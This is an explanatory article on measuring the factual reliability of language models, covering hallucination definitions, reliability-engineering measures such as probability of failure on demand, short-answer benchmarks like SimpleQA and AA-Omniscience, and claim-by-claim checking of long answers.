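# Measuring and correcting the factual reliability of language models

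## What factual reliability means

The factual reliability of a language model is the probability that its factual statements are correct in a stated kind of use. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce false sentences as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Engineers can measure how often hallucinations occur, and whether a correction has helped, using methods from reliability engineering, which assesses how often the computers in aircraft, railways and industrial plants fail.

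### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next word. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), no statement in this text is labeled true or false, and the model receives only examples of fluent language. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions.

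When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. No step in this loop involves looking anything up in an encyclopedia or database. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone. Developers can attach a search tool, which adds documents to the text the model is continuing, but the same loop still produces the answer.

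Language models learn patterns well, so errors in spelling and in matching parentheses disappear as models grow. A person's birthday follows no pattern, but a model can produce a plausible date even if the real one rarely or never appeared in its training data. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and the title of his doctoral dissertation, it gave three birthdays and three different titles, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Kalai co-wrote, argues that the training objective would produce errors even if every training text were free of them.

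### Truth, grounding, consistency and calibration

People who call a model's answers reliable may mean that they are true, grounded, consistent, or calibrated. An answer is true if it agrees with the world. It is grounded if it agrees with the documents supplied to the model, whether or not those documents are true. It is consistent if the model gives the same answer when the question is repeated or reworded. Answers are calibrated if the model's stated confidence matches the share of them that are correct.

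The question "How many moons does Saturn have?" shows how truth, groundedness and consistency differ. EarthSky's *More moons for Jupiter and Saturn! New totals here* (2026) reported that the Minor Planet Center, which registers such discoveries, announced 11 new moons on March 16, 2026, bringing the total to 285. NASA's web page *Saturn Moons* gives 274, the count before that announcement, and an older Science News article, *With 20 new moons, Saturn now has the most*, gives 82. If a developer supplies the NASA page, an answer of 274 is grounded but false, while an answer of 285 from the model's parametric knowledge is true but ungrounded. A model without any documents, trained largely on old articles, might answer 82 every time, which is consistent but wrong by more than 200 moons.

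Much of the confusion over hallucination comes from mixing up truth and grounding, which means support from a source text. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, the word spread to false statements about the world. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who tests general knowledge would not.

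They propose that every test specify three things: a reference world (what counts as true), the part of it available to the model, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under that specification. Without such a specification, a report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" could refer to either kind of error.

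Consistency matters because persistent and random errors do different kinds of harm. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two versions of the Llama 3 model a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain, and shuffled the options. One version's answer changed with the order. The other always chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary test counts one error for each version, but asking twice could alert a doctor to a problem with the first and not the second.

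The same study covered 16 models and eight sets of questions. On a medical set called Med-HALT, changing the form of the prompt moved overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but the models switched their answers on more than half of the questions. Ganesh and colleagues also found that existing techniques for detecting hallucinations mostly detect inconsistency, so they tend to miss errors like the tetracycline one. Several of the models were small and old by late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

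*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines consistency differently, keeping the prompt fixed and varying only the random sampling. It compares 15 sampled answers to the same question with the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. If all of these answers have the same wrong meaning, the model has made a self-consistent error. A model could be consistent by this definition and still change its answer when someone shuffles the options, so a consistency figure needs a note of what the tester varied.

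Calibration is a property of a set of answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each, it is well calibrated if about 70 of them are correct. A single answer given with 70% confidence isn't enough to judge calibration. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong almost all the time. For example, a model with no information about people's birthdays could answer "September 10" every time with a confidence of 1 in 365 and be well calibrated. OpenAI notes that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy and can be easier for a weaker model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

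### Faults, failures and the operational profile

Reliability engineers distinguish a defect in a system from the event in which it does damage. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A fault is the presumed cause, and it can lie dormant until something activates it. Whatever in a model's weights makes it answer 82 when asked how many moons Saturn has is a fault, even if nobody asks. A failure occurs each time a user asks and receives 82.

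Faults are harder to define than this suggests, even in ordinary software. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) observe in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that programmers usually identify a fault by the change that fixed it, though many other changes would have fixed it too. They therefore use the concept of a failure region, a set of inputs on which the program fails until a change corrects those failures. This concept suits language models rather well, because a tester can list the questions that produce the wrong moon count even though no line of code contains it.

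*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines three more terms used to express failures as a rate. A demand is one request to the system, here one question. The operational profile is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in actual use. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and it can be mistaken. An oracle that relied on NASA's page would accept 274 and mark 285 as an error.

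The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn from the operational profile:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

The sum is over all possible demands x. P(x) is the frequency of x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, recommend this measure for systems that act only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. For systems that continuously control a dangerous process, they prefer a rate of failures over time. Like the shutdown system, a question-answering system responds to separate demands.

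Suppose two people use the same model and ask it only three questions, in different proportions. The numbers are invented.

| Question | F(x) | Quiz writer asks | Nurse asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many milligrams are in a gram? | 0 (right) | 60% | 78% |
| In what year did a certain film come out? | 1 (wrong) | 39% | 2% |
| What is the maximum daily dose of a certain drug? | 1 (wrong) | 1% | 20% |
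| PFD | | 40% | 22% |

The quiz writer's PFD is 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.40 and the nurse's is 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. Both use the same model, with the same two faults. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Zhao gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. By a weighted average, a user with 90% of their questions from the first set and the rest from the second would get about 13% wrong answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 41%.

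An F(x) of exactly 0 or 1 is a simplification. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) states that conventional software that fails in certain circumstances will always fail in them, and that the uncertainty lies in when those circumstances will arise. A language model adds uncertainty because it draws its words at random. If it gets the film's year wrong in seven samples out of ten, F(x) for that question becomes 0.7, and the quiz writer's PFD falls to 0.283. Wording adds more variation, since users can phrase the same demand in many ways. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That experiment does not show how often real users use the formats that lower accuracy, and the operational profile would have to include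 that frequency.

In its full engineering sense, reliability covers a period of use rather than only the next question. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines it for language models as the probability that a model completes a given number of tasks without failure, when those tasks follow a given operational profile. If successive questions are independent, that probability is (1 − PFD) raised to the power of the number of questions. The nurse would get through ten questions without a false answer about 8% of the time, and the quiz writer about 0.6%. In a real conversation, earlier answers affect later ones, so this formula no longer holds.

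### Why a count of known errors is not a failure rate

The classic evidence on this comes from Edward Adams of IBM, who in 1984 published an analysis of faults in nine of the company's large software products. The data were design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*. About a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running time. IBM could learn of such faults because it had so many customers. Across 5,000 machines running continuously, a fault this rare causes about one failure a year. Littlewood and Strigini, Ladkin and Zhao all give the share as a third, while Littlewood puts it at more than 60%, but either figure is large enough for the argument.

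Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Fenton and Neil (1999) recount in *Software metrics* that a small proportion of the faults caused most failures in operation. They also report that, in a large commercial system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost none in use. Those modules may simply have had high fault counts because they were tested thoroughly.

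Adams's proportions are for IBM software of the 1970s and aren't evidence of how errors are spread in a language model, but the same arithmetic applies. A thousand known false answers, each to a question that comes up once in ten million, add 0.01 percentage points to the PFD, while a single false answer to a question that comes up once in a thousand adds 0.1.

A test built to find faults therefore needs different questions from a test built to estimate a failure rate. Frankl and colleagues call the first kind debug testing. The tester chooses hard or suspicious inputs to find faults that someone can then repair. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs from the same distribution as real use, so the failures users would meet most often tend to appear first. Debug testing may find more faults, but repairing them hardly improves the product if each would cause a failure only about once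 in 5,000 years of use. Frankl and colleagues compared the two methods mathematically by the program's reliability after repair, and found cases in which each did better.

Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres, and operational testing to the driving examination. Many public benchmarks, the fixed question sets that developers use to rank models, are closer to the lesson because they favour questions that models find hard. If a model fails 60 of 100 such questions, the 60% does not measure how often it would fail for users. A tester can still use the results by weighting each kind of question by how often it comes up in actual use, provided that the test includes every kind that matters. If one in fifty of the nurse's questions were that hard, those questions would contribute 1.2 percentage points to her PFD.

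### Reliability and safety

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) counts a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose equally, so it doesn't measure safety, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. They define reliability as continuity of correct service. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it fails often but its design ensures that no failure does serious harm.

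The quiz writer and the nurse show how much the two can differ. If the oracle flags only dangerous answers, which is how the international safety standard IEC 61508 uses the term PFD, the film question no longer counts. The quiz writer's figure then falls from 40% to 1%, while the nurse's falls only from 22% to 20%. The nurse has the more reliable service, but her risk of a dangerous answer is twenty times the quiz writer's. Neither figure covers deliberate attack, because an attacker picks the questions most likely to cause failure rather than following the operational profile.

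If a developer made the model decline every question about doses, the figure for dangerous failures would drop to zero for both users, though a refusal may also do harm when the nurse has no other source. The nurse's overall PFD would fall to 2% if declining is acceptable, but stay at 22% if the service is supposed to give doses. Zhao argues that the assessor has to settle such questions when defining failure, before counting starts.

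## Scoring short factual answers

Failure is easiest to define for short questions that have one correct answer. A short-answer benchmark consists of such questions and an answer key. Testers compare a model's responses with the key and mark each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI released one such benchmark, SimpleQA, in 2024. Google researchers published a corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, in 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and still uses it to test new models.

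### Writing the questions and checking the key

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The company hired people, whom it calls AI trainers, to write questions with a single, indisputable answer. For example, trainers had to ask which city or which company Barack and Michelle Obama met in, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both correctly answer "where". The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in the TV series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Trainers supplied a web page to support each answer. They also looked at responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong.

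A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer thought it had more than one answer or an answer that might change, or if all the sources came from one website.

To estimate how many faulty questions remained in SimpleQA, OpenAI gave 1,000 of them to a third trainer, whose answers did not match the key on 56. Staff reviewed all 56 and found that the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in 15 cases, and that the third trainer had answered incompletely or contradicted their own source in 13. The other 28 questions were faulty, so OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. This check would miss any error that all three trainers took from the same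 page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the benchmark's questions.

### Grading the answers

In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), models answered from parametric knowledge, without a web browser, and a judge model compared each response with the answer key. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer in the key is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is graded incorrect, and "I don't know" is graded not attempted. A response that names Weghorst is also incorrect if it adds, however tentatively, that van Dijk scored too. When OpenAI staff read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with the judge model on two.

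Wei and colleagues combine two percentages into a single F-score: the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. The F-score is their harmonic mean. For n questions with c correct and i incorrect answers, it works out as:

F = 2c / (n + c + i)

One more guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the F-score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 38% gains on average from any guess that has more than a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can favour guessing, and suggest instead giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts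 right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested came close.

The penalty can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined to answer 35%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4% against 35.0%, but with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, Claude would have scored higher, −7.2 against −22.6.

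### Correcting SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that SimpleQA was repetitive and unbalanced as well as partly wrong. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and about a third of its answers were dates. They cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages and tracked the effect on the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Stage | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
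|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Removal of sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balancing of topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Removal of questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Acceptable ranges for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
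| Removal of the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Haas and colleagues looked for near-duplicates with one program that scores how similar two questions are in meaning, and then another that compares their words. They looked for conflicting sources by comparing the original web pages with answers from several models that could search the web. They corrected some answers and dropped questions that were ambiguous or had sources they could not reconcile.

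That stage removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, far more than the 3% that OpenAI estimated were faulty. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because in the earlier stages Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Models tend to be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so this choice probably raised the share of faulty questions.

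The original judge model marked an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as incorrect because the key gave 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues now accept numerical answers within about 5% for very large numbers and 1% for medium-sized ones, but still require small counts to be exact. They also had the judge model grade the same responses ten times. After reading the responses whose grades varied most, they changed the model's instructions so that a response listing several possible answers counts as not attempted unless it settles on one.

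The instructions given to the model also affect the results. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the same 1,000 questions, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that a wrong answer carries no penalty. The average share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI reports only the percentage correct, so its figures show how much a model can recall but no longer whether it would admit to not knowing.

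### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis gives models the opposite instruction, telling them that it is better to say they don't know than to give a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other established sources, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer concerns a web page rather than programming.

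A judge model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect, or not attempted. The answer key lists the heating value of coal coke as 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. A response that admits not knowing is graded as not attempted. Some of the rules are so strict that a few of the answers the benchmark counts as hallucinations are merely incomplete. For example, if the key lists 1.5.0 as the version of the NumPy software library in which a feature first appeared, "1.5" is incorrect.

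With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three main measures are:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. Under this rule, guessing raises the score on average only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Other scoring schemes tell the model in advance how confident it should be before answering. The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one.

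Take two invented models that each answer 1,000 questions, with no partially correct responses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 600 |
| Incorrect | 240 | 100 |
| Not attempted | 60 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| F-score | 72% | 71% |
| Net score | 46 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate (share of questions not answered correctly) | 80% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24% | 10% |

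Model A leads on accuracy and, narrowly, on F-score. Model B leads on every other measure. Model A's hallucination rate is 240/300, or 80%, although it answers only 24% of the questions wrongly. Model A gives 100 more correct answers than Model B but also 140 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.71 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may be true for someone who writes quizzes and checks every answer, but it is unlikely to be for a nurse who looks up doses.

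### Scores in December 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original benchmark with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%) on its leaderboard.

The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable 5.2, which scores 79% correct and 67 net, answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. The remaining 9% of its responses are partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. The model gives a false answer to roughly one in eight questions on this difficult test, so it would be badly wrong to report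 that the best model "hallucinates more than half the time".

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. At that rate, wrong answers make up at most about 4% of all questions, about a third of Fable 5.2's share. But Fable 5.2, at different settings, takes the top three places on net score, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model scores above 64. This means that neither can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly at the settings that gave the 4% rates. The Gemini models either have less factual knowledge than Fable 5.2 or decline more questions that they could have answered, but they produce far fewer false answers.

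Hallucination rates are hard to compare between models because each model's rate covers only the questions that model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, those questions are about a fifth of the test. It gets 12% of the test wrong and declines or only partly answers another 9%. If it learned the answers to that 9% and still got the same 12% wrong, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, even though it would be more useful and give no more wrong answers than before.

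A milder version of this happened on the original benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. This increase of 1.8 percentage points equaled the gain in accuracy, so the net score did not change. The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate greatly overstates the increase in wrong answers.

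Published Fable scores describe the service that customers get, not purely one model, because Anthropic sends requests flagged by its safety filters to another Claude model. According to Artificial Analysis, this fallback produced about 4% of the output in its wider set of tests of Fable 5.1.

A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 8%. A small model can achieve a rate like this by abstaining. Suppose one gets 10 of 1,000 questions right and 80 wrong, and declines the other 910. Its hallucination rate is 80/990, or 8%, even though it gives eight wrong answers for every correct one. Its accuracy is 1% and its net score is −7. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a real model, MiniCPM5-1B, scored −1 on the original benchmark because it declined the vast majority of questions. That was the highest score among models of its size.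 Abstaining is sensible for a model that knows so little, but it doesn't make the model a good source of facts.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. In November 2025, that net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Only three scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A net score of zero would now be far below the leaders' scores.

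### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when leading models get nearly all of it right, so their scores no longer show which is better. TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019) were already saturated when OpenAI wrote SimpleQA. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed the saturated questions, added new ones, repaired some that were ambiguous or wrong, and changed the judge model. Version 1.1 has harder questions, and most models score lower on it without having become worse, so comparing scores across the two versions does not show progress over time.

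Contamination is the presence of test questions and their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recite the answers without knowing any more about the rest of the subject. OpenAI published all of SimpleQA, so its questions and answers could end up in training data, and Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of its original 6,000 questions, and version 1.1 of the test contains none of those 600.

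Artificial Analysis also compares each model's net score on the public questions of version 1.1 with its score on the private ones. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should do better on those. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.991, and the average public score was 0.2 points below the private one. This is reassuring, but it mainly provides a baseline, since developers had had little chance to train on the newly published questions. A later model that did much better on the public questions would be suspect. If the private questions leaked as well, both scores would rise and the comparison would not detect the leak.

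### Limits of short-answer tests

All three benchmarks deliberately leave out easy questions, so their error rates don't estimate how often users get wrong answers. Choosing questions that particular models get wrong can also distort the ranking. GPT-4o was one of the three models that Haas and colleagues used to pick difficult questions, and its F-score was 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which belong to the same family as another of the three, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. The average across all 13 models hardly changed. GPT-5 wrote the questions in AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may suit models of the same family.

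Models also take these tests without tools that many users have. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools answer almost every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. A low score is evidence of gaps in a model's parametric knowledge, which a chatbot with web search may well fill. Google's FACTS suite includes a separate test for models with a search tool.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that knows every true answer will score about 97%. Those errors explain at most 3 of the 60 points a model loses at 40% accuracy, but could explain 3 of the 5 it loses at 95%. If AA-Omniscience v1.1 had the same error rate in its key, up to a quarter of Fable 5.2's wrong answers could be due to the key. A model that scored well above 97% on such a test would have to be reproducing the key's mistakes, either because it had seen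 the key or because it had learned the same errors from the same web pages.

AA-Omniscience is entirely in English and relies heavily on American and British sources, so its results may not carry over to other languages or legal systems. The short format is also a limitation, because a model that gives the right date when asked only for that date may still get dates wrong in a page-long biography. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy in long answers.

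## Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or a research summary can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single mark of correct or incorrect doesn't measure how much of it is true. Testers split the answer into claims and check each one. This takes people a long time, so a language model usually splits the answer, searches for evidence and judges each claim, and its mistakes affect the score.

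### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a model answers a question about Saturn's moons with this invented paragraph:

> Saturn has 274 known moons. The largest is Titan, which Christiaan Huygens discovered in 1655 and which is bigger than the planet Mercury. The Cassini spacecraft landed on it in 2005. It is fairly easy to see with a small telescope. Would you like some tips on observing it?

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called VERIFY that could check the text. VERIFY splits the text into units and labels each by type, such as fact, instruction, disclaimer or question. It drops the closing question, which contains nothing to check. It then rewrites the remaining six units so that each makes sense alone, for example by changing "landed on it" to "landed on Titan". For each claim, it writes a Google query, looks at the results, and refines the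 query over five rounds. Finally, a judge model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, unsupported or undecidable.

| Claim after rewriting | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn has 274 known moons. | The count has been 285 since March 2026. | Unsupported |
| Saturn's largest moon is Titan. | Sources agree. | Supported |
| Christiaan Huygens discovered Titan in 1655. | Sources agree. | Supported |
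| Titan is bigger than Mercury. | Titan is about 5,150 km across, Mercury about 4,880 km. | Supported |
| The Cassini spacecraft landed on Titan in 2005. | The Huygens probe landed. Cassini, which had carried it, stayed in orbit around Saturn. | Unsupported |
| Titan is fairly easy to see with a small telescope. | It depends on what counts as easy. | Undecidable |

The evidence supports three of the six claims, so the paragraph's factual precision (the share of its claims that the evidence supports) is 50%. With only NASA's older count as evidence, it would be 67%.

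Splitting can also introduce errors, though it seems to work well on simple text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *ElementCheck* that splitting often removes context the judge needs. Their program checks simple sentences whole and examines the parts separately only when a sentence links many things. It ran about 21 searches per answer, compared with 94 for SAFE, an older program that scored slightly lower overall on the same answers.

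### From biographies to research reports

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the method in *FActScore* (2023). They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into facts, 26 to 41 on average depending on the system, and checked them against Wikipedia. A system's score is the average share of facts in each biography that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. When two freelancers checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels. These systems are long out of date, but most later tests use some version of the procedure.

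Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. For each of the three systems, its best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. Its accuracy on individual facts could still be below 98%, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in an average. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so its overall score could be further off than that of a weaker model whose mistakes balanced.

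Biographies checked against Wikipedia are an easy case. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues released the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia and adds a step that removes irrelevant claims. They released it with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long answers and cover 38 topics.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built FactBench from 1,000 questions in real chatbot conversations, chosen because they had produced many unsupported or undecidable claims, which makes it a form of debug testing. To test VERIFY, they had people label 4,467 units from 160 answers. Two annotators judged each unit and agreed on 85.9% of the factuality labels. VERIFY's scores for whole answers correlated better with human scores than those of three other methods, including SAFE. Another method, Factcheck-GPT, was generally more accurate than VERIFY on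 individual claims, partly because when a search finds nothing it falls back on the model's own knowledge, which is least dependable for recent facts.

Factual precision scores depend heavily on the method used to measure them. On the hardest questions in FactBench, GPT-4o's factual precision was 57% according to FActScore, 67% according to SAFE, 76% according to VERIFY and 87% according to Factcheck-GPT. The methods differ in how they split answers into claims and how they judge those claims, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

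Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, extended claim checking to AI-written research reports, whose claims often rest on several scientific papers. They recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check reports in their own fields. They hid test claims with known answers among the others, and most of these test claims contained planted errors. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Huang and colleagues then showed them AI checkers' verdicts and evidence, which the specialists could accept or reject. After three rounds, with a stronger checker each time, 90.9% of the labels on the test claims were correct.

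The *DeepFact* checker reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks follow-up questions about each one. It agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of claims when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and on 87.2% with GPT-5. SAFE agreed on 55.9%, and VeriScore, a similar program from 2024, on 52.5%. Both scored lower than a program that labelled every claim "supported" would have, because about 59% of the claims in the test were supported. SAFE and VeriScore read only the short extracts that a search engine displays, and they tend to reject a claim when no extract confirms it.

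The specialists had revised their labels after seeing this checker's verdicts, which may inflate its score. The checker is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $35 for an answer with 30 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

### Precision, recall and length

Factual precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can raise its precision by saying less. If 24 of its 30 claims are right, it scores 80%, but if it keeps only the ten it is most confident in, it may score 100%. FActScore also excludes people the model declines to write about, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the number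 of facts per answer alongside the score.

The usual remedy is to add recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. Nobody has a complete list of those facts for an open question, so SAFE's metric, F1@K, uses a target number K instead. With S supported claims out of T:

Precision P = S / T

Recall R = the smaller of 1 and S / K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 64, an answer with 30 claims, 27 of them supported, has a precision of 90%, a recall of 42% and an F1@64 of 57%. A longer answer with 80 claims, 64 of them supported, has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1@64 of 89%. The longer answer scores much higher, although it contains 16 unsupported claims and the shorter one only three. That ranking may suit a reader who needs a thorough overview, but the nurse looking up doses would probably prefer the shorter answer.

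The choice of K also affects the score. In LongFact results cited in *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. They retrieve documents about each question, extract a list of facts, and have a judge model rate how relevant and central each fact is. Recall is the share of listed facts that the answer covers, and testers can give the important ones more weight. This method avoids setting an arbitrary number of facts, but its list still depends on which documents the search returns.

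VERIFY corrects for length differently. Its hallucination score is the number of unsupported claims plus half the number of undecidable ones, divided by the square root of the number of checkable claims. The Saturn paragraph scores (2 + 0.5) / √6, or about 1.0. An answer four times as long with the same mix of claims would score about 2.0. A simple count of errors would be four times as high for the longer answer, while the percentage of errors would be the same.

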